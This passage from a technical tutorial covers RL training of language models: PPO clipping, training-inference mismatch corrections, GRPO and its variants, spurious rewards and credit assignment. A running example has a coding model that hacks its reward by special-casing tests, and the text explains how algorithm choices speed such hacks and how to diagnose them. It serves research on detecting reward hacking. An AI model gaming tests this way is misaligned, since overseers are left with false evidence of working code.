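The advantages, usually from GAE, stay fixed during all the updates on a batch. Methods without a critic leave out the value loss.

### What the clip fraction shows

On the first update for each batch, the current and old weights are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. If a run makes only one update per batch, this is true of every update, so PPO is an ordinary policy gradient with a critic and changing $\epsilon$ does nothing. Each optimizer step counts as an update, so one pass over a batch in four minibatches is four updates.

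Clipping also doesn't limit the size of a single update. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the first update of the three-answer example raises the probability of the correct fix from 0.20 to 0.257. The ratio is then 1.28, which is outside the band, but clipping didn't prevent this because PPO computed the gradient when the ratio was still 1. In a second update on the same batch, PPO clips the correct fix. Its probability still rises to 0.274, because PPO keeps lowering the probability of the broken fix and the probabilities must sum to 1. In a network, updates for other answers also change a clipped answer's probability through the shared weights.

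Training logs usually report the *clip fraction*, the share of tokens with ratios outside the band. Some code counts only the tokens whose gradient the clip removed, so figures from two codebases may not be comparable. A rising clip fraction means that, by the later updates on a batch, the probabilities of more tokens have already moved far from their values under the old policy. A clip fraction of zero can mean that the policy barely moved or that there was only one update per batch. The clip fraction does not measure distance from the reference policy, because the band moves with the old policy.

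For the same reason, clipping offers little protection against a rare hack. Even if clipping kept every answer's ratio at or below 1.2 in each batch, special-casing could grow from 1% to 50% of answers in 22 batches.

### The case against clipping ratios

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% has moved, but its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band. The total variation in a state is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates it from one sample. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, also note that ratio clipping doesn't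 explicitly enforce a trust region, a problem that researchers had identified before PPO was used on language models.

Qi and colleagues propose an alternative, DPPO, which blocks an update when the sampled token's probability has changed by more than a fixed amount. They tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO did so, but importance-weighted policy gradients without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models.

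They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of updates. These were on tokens from answers with negative advantages, where the token's probability was already more than 0.5 below its value at sampling. Blocking only those updates kept training stable. PPO would also clip these updates if it used the same sampling probabilities, because a drop of 0.5 always gives a ratio of 0.5 or less, so this result doesn't show that ratio clipping is too loose. Larger runs give better evidence on stability. In those runs, GRPO, which uses the same clipping as PPO, collapsed in at least one setting, while DPPO stayed stable.

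More direct evidence that clipping slows learning comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which learned faster when the clip was removed for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Most of the clipped tokens had low probabilities. DPPO also raised the score from a learned reward model faster than GRPO did. A rule that raises the probability of rare useful tokens faster should do the same for rare hacks, which is a drawback for research on reward hacking.

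Some limit on how far the policy moves still seems necessary. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more than the importance ratio in GRPO. That fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that adding the ratio to RAFT without clipping made RAFT perform worse.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

The generation software, here called the *sampler*, and the training software, the *trainer*, can assign very different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the trainer 0, even though both used identical weights.

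Rounding is one cause, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in 4-bit arithmetic, where $(0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3$ but $0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2$. The sampler works token by token and the trainer processes whole answers at once, so they add in different orders. Other causes are bugs and *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, a tiny difference can change which parts run. Software that uses a fixed order of operations removes some of the mismatch but runs more slowly.

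Besides these numerical differences, asynchronous training introduces samples from older weights, because generation and updates run at the same time. Even a single long answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The problem is worse with agents, since some coding tasks finish in minutes and others take hours or days.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting the ratio between the current trainer and the old sampler:

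$$\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{trainer}}_\theta}{\pi^{\mathrm{sampler}}_{\mathrm{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{trainer}}_\theta}{\pi^{\mathrm{trainer}}_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{trainer}}_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{sampler}}_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

Code that stores the sampler's own probabilities clips the whole product. With one update per batch, any clipping then comes from mismatch or stale weights. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities instead, the update ratio starts at 1 and the clip fraction at zero, however large the mismatch is. Qi and colleagues found that switching their stable method to recomputed probabilities made the mismatch grow until training collapsed. The widely used library verl also supports a three-policy setup, which clips only the movement from a separate trainer policy and corrects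 for the sampler with importance weights.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, describes training collapses that often began with one or a few tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. This is easy to miss in a log of the mean difference, so it is worth logging the maximum too.

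### Truncated importance sampling

The direct remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by its mismatch ratio. Because a few ratios can be enormous, Yao and colleagues cap them, a method called *truncated importance sampling* (TIS). With $p$ for the trainer's probability and $q$ for the sampler's, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim q}\big[\min(p/q,\, C)\; A_t\, \nabla \log p\,\big]$$

A typical cap is $C = 2$. A token like those in *LongCat-Next*, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$, gets a weight of 0.025 and almost drops out of the update. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 40 and the cap reduces it to 2, which limits noise but leaves some bias. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the paper version of this work, reports that TIS stabilizes training even with a heavily quantized sampler. Several training libraries have adopted it.

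The evidence for TIS is mixed. In a stability test, Qi and colleagues found that runs with TIS collapsed earlier than runs of the same methods without the cap. They suggest that the cap reduces the weight of rare tokens too much. In experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, TIS was among the best methods, while DPPO collapsed sooner as the mismatch increased, after about 160, 80 and 20 steps. Different test conditions probably explain part of the disagreement. Marek and Ryabinin added artificial noise to the sampler's weights, took one step per batch and used default settings for every method, whereas Qi and colleagues studied the ordinary mismatch between two programs. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

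### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin explain why such small differences can ruin a run. Write $s = \nabla \log p(a_t)$ for the trainer's score function and $\bar s$ for its average over tokens from the sampler. After any given prefix, the expected update for a reward $R$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

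The score function of the trainer's distribution $p$ averages to zero over samples from $p$. If the sampler's distribution $q$ differs from $p$, the average $\bar s$ generally isn't zero, and the resulting drift pushes the trainer toward the sampler even when the reward contains no information.

Suppose every answer in the three-answer example earns 1, and a numerical error makes the sampler special-case the tests 3% of the time when the trainer's probability is 1%. For separate logits, $\bar s$ is $q - p$, so the expected push on special-casing is +0.02, compared with +0.013 from the real rewards at the start of training. If the sampler never changed, the trainer would reach 3% and stop. But the next sampler is a copy of the new trainer with the same kind of error, so it again special-cases more often than the trainer. In principle, a software fault could therefore raise the rate of a behaviour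 that the reward doesn't favour.

This explains why, in their experiments, training only on correct answers was the one stable choice on a fixed dataset but the least stable when the sampler kept copying the trainer. Subtracting the group's mean reward helps but doesn't remove the drift, because the expected advantage at a particular point in an answer usually isn't zero. A perfect value function would remove the drift on average.

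*Score centering* removes it without a critic by replacing $s$ with $s - \bar s$. Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token, which take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 largest probabilities per token and approximate the rest, which adds less than 1% to training time.

They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With an 8-bit sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also reduced the sampler's stored attention data to 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. Under the most severe mismatch, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%, and no other method reached 5%. With a smaller model whose sampler received new weights only every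 64 steps, combining score centering with TIS or a similar correction worked best. They deliberately made the mismatch severe and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so these results are only indirect evidence about long runs with milder mismatch.

In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found cases where score centering fails. It still evaluates a token by how the old sampler would finish the answer, which becomes misleading when the policy has moved far from that sampler or when an action changes what an agent can do next. They added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the sampler's. The table shows final scores in percent on three agent tasks, averaged over three runs.

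| Method | WebShop | TextWorld Cooking | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| Importance weights with PPO clipping | 74.8 | 99.7 | 9.4 |
| Score centering | 41.4 | 99.1 | 12.3 |
| Score centering with TIS | 52.2 | 92.1 | 12.3 |
| Score centering with TIS and KL penalty | 74.8 | 99.9 | 14.0 |

PPO-style clipping does as well as the new method on WebShop and nearly as well on TextWorld, so the added complexity isn't always necessary. Score centering averaged 41.4 on WebShop with a standard deviation of 36 across runs, so a single run would be weak evidence. Bai and colleagues found that estimating $\bar s$ from random draws worked better than using the top 128 tokens, although Marek and Ryabinin had found no difference between the top 128 and the full vocabulary.

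### Telling mismatch from reward hacking

A sudden fall in quality can come from training-inference mismatch, reward hacking or poor settings. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of mismatch by using a purpose-built training system without any as a control. It finds that mismatch alone is a significant trigger of collapse.

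The two failures usually look different in the logs:

| Measurement | Collapse from mismatch | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Falls, often quickly | Rises or stays high |
| True reward | Falls with the proxy | Stalls or falls while the proxy holds up |
| Trainer–sampler differences | Grow | Need not change |
| Entropy and gradient norm | Often surge together | Can stay smooth |
| Answers | Often broken text | Often fluent, with a recognizable trick |

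*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook of failed training runs, describes a case that fits the last column, in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and evaluation diverge like this, Verma recommends first checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour.

Each of these signs has exceptions. A policy that exploits a reward model can also produce broken text. With stale weights, the logged reward measures the old sampler, and Bai and colleagues saw it stay high while the current policy got worse. If the researcher evaluates the current policy only on the true reward, this looks the same as a gap between proxy and true reward. A growing mismatch doesn't prove a cause either, since *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that it changes with the optimization and that lowering the learning rate suppresses it.

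A more reliable test is to load the saved weights into the most exact software available, generate new answers and score them on both the proxy and the true reward. If both scores are low, the weights are damaged and mismatch is a possible cause. A high proxy score with a low true score indicates reward hacking. If both scores are high, the weights are fine and the fault is in the sampler.

The next step is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the fall, with the mismatch removed or corrected, and see whether the fall happens again. Several restarts are necessary because onset times vary between identical runs. A correction can also change how fast the policy learns, so it is fairer to compare hack rates at equal proxy reward than at equal step counts.

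Both problems can occur in the same run. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model to write fast GPU code, and its progress stalled while entropy and gradient norms were very high. Rejecting samples with a large mismatch stabilized the run but didn't increase the maximum share of fast programs. The model still wrote easy, correct code with little speedup, which the paper calls "lazy optimization".

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) uses "objective-level hacking" for spurious training signals that arise when an algorithm distorts the weights of tokens. The term can be confused with reward hacking, but these signals can arise even with a perfect grader, so fixing the reward wouldn't help.

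## GRPO and the algorithms derived from it

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is PPO without a critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as RLOO does. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the memory and computation needed for a critic as large as the policy. GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1, and most later algorithms for reasoning models change one or two of its terms.

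### The objective

For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \ldots, y_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. GRPO maximizes the expected value of $(L_1+\cdots+L_G)/G$, where answer $i$ contributes

$$L_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)$$

and has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

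The advantage $A_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward exceeds its group's average. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping come from PPO. The last term, $k_{i,t}$, estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy at each token. PPO for RLHF usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage, but GRPO puts it directly in the loss. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each answer.

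*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. It made one update per batch, so the clip had no effect. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH dataset. The reward came from a learned reward model, although people now associate GRPO with verifiers. In the iterative version, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current policy at the start of each round, so a small KL value in such a run doesn't mean the model is still close to where it began.

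The group of eight from the three-answer example has a mean reward of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

| Answer | Samples | Reward | Minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 2 | 1 | +0.56 | +0.96 |
| Broken fix | 5 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| Test special-casing | 1 | 1.5 | +1.06 | +1.82 |

These are the RLOO advantages multiplied by 1.5. Within one group, the two methods give the same update direction, but they weight groups differently.

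### Dividing by the standard deviation

The table below shows pass/fail rewards in groups of 16.

| Answers that pass | GRPO, pass | GRPO, fail | Mean subtracted only, pass | Mean subtracted only, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

Subtracting the mean alone gives the unbiased gradient, up to a constant. Dividing by the standard deviation as well shifts weight toward prompts the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The division multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 1% pass rate, relative to one with a 50% pass rate, by five in very large groups and by about two in groups of 16. *What Broke & Why* describes the effect as larger advantages on very easy and very hard prompts, but only the rarer outcome gets a larger advantage, and the root-mean-square advantage is 1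 in every group with mixed results.

Normalization also removes the scale of the reward. Suppose a reward model gives seven answers a score of 2.00 and the eighth a score of 2.02. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had passed a test that the other seven failed. Small score differences that are probably noise can therefore cause updates as large as those caused by real differences in quality. But normalization also limits the effect of a single extremely high score, because no answer in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65.

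Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare hack take over sooner. When seven answers fix the bug and one special-cases the tests, subtracting the mean gives special-casing an advantage of +0.44, and dividing by the standard deviation raises this to +2.65. In the exact-gradient run of the three-answer example, dividing every update by the exact standard deviation moves the takeover from about update 875 to about update 65. Part of this speedup comes from the larger step size, but the takeover still comes at around update 155 if the learning rate is lowered so that the first update is as large as it was without the division. Normalizing within sampled groups of eight would speed up the takeover less, because most groups contain no hack while hacks are rare.

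If all rewards in a group are equal, only the KL term contributes to the gradient from those answers. When a model passes 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain only passes. Late in training, a batch can therefore contain far fewer useful prompts than total prompts.

### Three ways to average the token losses

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the policy gradient has no $1/|y_i|$ factor. Suppose a group contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400, and the length limit is 1,000 tokens. The table shows the weight of each token and the total weight of each answer, before multiplying by the advantage.

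| Divide by | Token in short answer | Token in long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own length, then the number of answers | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All tokens in the group | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A constant, here 2 × 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

GRPO uses the first method. If both answers are wrong and have the same advantage, it penalizes each token in the long answer only a quarter as much as each token in the short one, so the policy shifts toward long wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. The overall effect on length depends on how often the model is right.

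The second method weights all tokens in the group equally, but its divisor still varies. If the long answer grew to 900 tokens, each token in the short answer would lose half its weight. The third method keeps every token's weight fixed and matches the policy gradient up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can compensate for. Switching methods changes the size of the gradient as well as the length bias, so a fair comparison needs a separately tuned learning rate for each.

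### Dr. GRPO and the growth of answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning first, wrote longer answers as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, attribute part of such growth to GRPO's loss. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length.

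"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Since length also grew under Dr. GRPO while the model was improving, GRPO's loss explains only some of the growth. Dr. GRPO changes two terms at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, though the length term is the obvious cause of GRPO's longer wrong answers.

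Samineni and colleagues found the same bias in their simplified version of GRPO. Training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone, as expected from the arithmetic.

PPO runs can have this bias too. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO implementations, including verl, and all five divided the loss by answer length even though PPO's formula doesn't. Some earlier studies that reported reasoning growing longer during RL used this code. Anyone studying length as a form of reward hacking, for example with a reward model that scores long answers higher, should therefore check the loss code before attributing longer answers to the reward.

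### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with a failed attempt to replicate DeepSeek's result. Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. The paper drops the KL penalty, because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and adds the following changes one after another.

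| Setup | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty on very long answers | 41 |
| + average over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DAPO's changes to how truncated answers are scored address noise in the reward. GRPO penalized every answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO's gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so answer lengths in a DAPO run partly reflect this penalty.

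DAPO helps rare tokens by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 loses its upward gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The higher limit also helps rare hacks. If the probability of special-casing grew by the maximum ratio in every batch, it would rise from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

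*Dynamic sampling* discards prompts on which all answers pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It gave the largest gain, but each gain depends on the changes already in place. Average reward logged after filtering leaves out every prompt that the policy always passes, including any it always passes by hacking, so researchers should measure reward and hack rate before filtering.

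*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (July 2026) describes the three algorithms by what each does with the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

### GSPO and CISPO

Two further algorithms change the importance ratio. Both came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, which, as Lambert notes, are known for numerical problems.

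Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling because importance ratios correct for a difference between distributions only when averaged over many samples. GRPO has one sampled token at each position, so its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over a long answer. In their 48-layer Qwen model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts that processed the same text, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. To train the model with GRPO, they had to store the old choice of experts and replay it.

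Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

It then clips whole answers. Because averaging keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Even with these narrow limits, an answer of 1,000 tokens can become 1.5 times as likely before it reaches the upper limit, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely.

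With these settings, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned faster and needed no replay of experts. Clip fractions from the two algorithms are therefore not comparable. GSPO still divides by the standard deviation, and its gradient still contains $1/|y_i|$, so it has both biases that Dr. GRPO removes.

GSPO's benefit may come from clipping whole answers rather than from the averaged ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* tested versions with and without the ratio on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO obscures credit for individual tokens and that its tight clipping limits can slow learning. The first objection gives little reason to prefer GRPO, which already gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

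Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), caps each token's ratio and multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by it as a fixed weight, much as truncated importance sampling does for mismatched software. Tokens whose ratios pass the limit therefore keep contributing to every update on a batch, whereas PPO can drop them. When MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. CISPO would also keep raising the probability of a rare hack's tokens after PPO would have stopped.

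| Algorithm | Standard deviation | Averaging | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by it | Per answer | Clips tokens |
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves it out | Constant | Clips tokens |
| DAPO | Divides, drops groups where it is zero | All tokens in the group | Clips tokens, with a higher upper limit |
| GSPO | Divides by it | Per answer | Clips whole answers |
| CISPO | Divides by it | All tokens in the group | Caps the weight, keeps the gradient |

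Two open recipes from autumn 2026 build on GSPO. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of tasks, uses it at every stage because token ratios become unstable over long runs. *Glasseek* (2026) starts from GSPO to train search agents. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used DAPO's objective without a KL penalty. These examples are too few to establish a standard, and "we used GRPO" can mean any combination of the settings in the table.

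### Random rewards that improve a model

A reward that is independent of the answer gives an expected policy gradient of zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still found that GRPO with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much better at MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The paper's first version listed the gain for each kind of reward.

| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
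|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer among the model's own samples | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping. For a token with probability 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the ratio of new to old probability can't exceed 1.11, so PPO's rule never clips an upward push, but it stops downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. For a token at 0.01, the rule limits both directions. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel, so clipping leaves a drift toward whatever the model already tends to write. For this model, that included reasoning in Python code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, a run with one update per batch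 shouldn't drift, because clipping never occurs.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, as theory predicts, but with GRPO it rose under one random seed and fell under another. In a two-armed bandit with equal rewards, GRPO also drifted toward the arm the policy was more likely to choose, while REINFORCE didn't. These results support the claim that GRPO is biased toward likely behaviour, but not that this bias reliably improves reasoning.

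A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems during training. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no meaningful gain and only correct rewards gave stable improvement. The paper says clipping also contributes, by favouring memorized answers because they are already likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers where the model switches to memorized answers.

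The starting score may also have been too low. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard Qwen prompt template and at 69.0% with no template. Shao's group later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt raised the score by 19.4% over the default. Either change recovers most of the random-reward gain without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among RL results that they think look better than they are because of weak baselines.

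Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and contamination accounts. They derive a bound on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They tie the benefit to how strong the model already is.

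*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It adds that the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. The evidence for contamination and weak baselines is strong for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and the disagreement is mostly about other models and benchmarks.

This makes several controls worthwhile in an experiment on a new reward: a run with random rewards, the untrained model's best score with any reasonable prompt, a second model family, and a benchmark newer than the model. The random-reward run is also useful in research on reward hacking. If special-casing becomes as common with random rewards as with rewards from the real tests, the algorithm is amplifying a behavior the model already had, and fixing the tests wouldn't remove it.

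## Credit assignment across tokens, turns and tool calls

Suppose an agent tries to repair a program over 21 turns, each with some reasoning and a tool call. On turn 2 it opens either the file that contains the bug or an unused old copy with a similar name. Its work on the other 20 turns is equally good either way. If it opened the right file, the tests pass and the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The reward comes only after thousands of tokens, and *credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of them were responsible for it.

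*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives typical lengths. An answer to a grade-school maths problem has 200 to 800 tokens. A run in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, or ALFWorld, a simulated household, has 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Software tasks from SWE-bench take 20 to over 100 turns and often more than 100,000 tokens.

### The same advantage for every token

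GRPO and RLOO give every token in a run the same advantage, which is known as *uniform credit*. This is right on average, because the outcome of a run is a noisy measure of how good any one choice in it was, and the effects of the other choices cancel out over many runs. But a single successful run reinforces everything in it, including pointless tool calls.

To see how the noise grows, suppose every turn offers two options with probability 0.5 each and has its own logit, and only the choice of file affects the reward. With the exact baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. Each run pushes the logit for the file choice by 0.25 toward the right file, and every other logit by 0.25 in a random direction. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of these random pushes combined.

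| Turns | Push on the decisive choice | Noise in one run | Runs to average before the noise is as small as the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 20 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 100 |

With uniform credit and a group of four runs, each irrelevant choice has a 1 in 8 chance of correlating perfectly with the outcomes. In a 21-turn task, two or three irrelevant choices will typically get as strong an update as the decisive one, the file choice. Exact advantages for each turn would remove this noise, because they would be zero everywhere except at the file choice.

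Real runs don't follow this table exactly. Zhang notes that the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the runs vary, so no single multiplier relates noise to length in every case. The survey also describes an "echo trap" in the agent-training framework RAGEN, where agents trained on sparse final rewards ended up repeating the same safe actions.

In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced uniform credit with unequal token weights for agents that write reasoning and then a short action. The action makes up only 3% to 15% of the tokens. Their method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens less weight in the loss and gives action tokens more weight where a frozen reference model was uncertain. With PPO, it beat equal weights in all eight combinations of four environments and two model sizes. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's success on small Sudoku puzzles rose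 from 16.2% to 81.4%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of buying the right product in WebShop rose from 22.7% to 36.7%.

These gains don't show that uniform credit moves the update in the wrong direction. ActFocus changes the tokens' weights but not their advantages, so its update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. It also divides by the sum of the weights, so if 4% of tokens are actions and reasoning tokens have a weight of 0.1, each action token counts about seven times as much as before. This resembles a higher learning rate on actions. On two of the four tasks, the larger models' responses kept growing under equal weights but not under ActFocus, though the reward was the same. GRPO's division by answer length is therefore not the only way a loss can lengthen reasoning.

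### Methods by unit of credit

Zhang's survey, first published in April 2026 and updated through July, covers 69 papers and sorts them by the unit that receives credit and by how they compute it. These are some of the main approaches:

| Unit | Method | Source of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Critic or VinePPO | Change in the estimated chance of success |
| Reasoning step | Process reward model | A grade for each step |
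| Reasoning step | SPRO | Drop in the chance of a right answer when the step is removed |
| Turn | IGPO | Rise in the log-probability of success after the turn |
| Turn | GiGPO | Comparison of runs that reached the same state |
| Turn | HCAPO | A language model's review of the finished run |
| Agent in a team | SHARP | Average contribution over many possible teams |

The survey doesn't rank them, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. Few of the papers show how much results vary between training runs. Of the 42 papers the survey audited for this, 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents reported repeated training.

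A transcript may also lack the information needed to assign credit. Suppose a hidden server setting fully determines which of two calls the agent makes, and every run succeeds. The log can't show whether the other call would have failed, because the agent never made it under the same setting. A language model that reviews the log can only estimate the call's effect. Measuring it requires restoring the environment to its earlier state and trying both calls.

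### Rewards for steps and tokens

A process reward model (PRM) grades each step of an answer. Having people label the training steps is expensive. PRM800K, the best-known dataset, has 800,000 step labels for only 12,000 problems. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by generating several continuations from each step and marking the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

Such a label estimates the chance of success from that point, so it is a value, and adding up these labels as if they were rewards causes problems. Suppose a wrong solution has steps graded 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a right one has two steps graded 0.95 each. The wrong solution gets the higher total, 2.8 against 1.9. Yang and colleagues point to summation as a main cause of hacking with PRMs. A method called PURE uses the lowest grade instead of the sum, which gives 0.1 for the wrong solution and 0.95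 for the right one.

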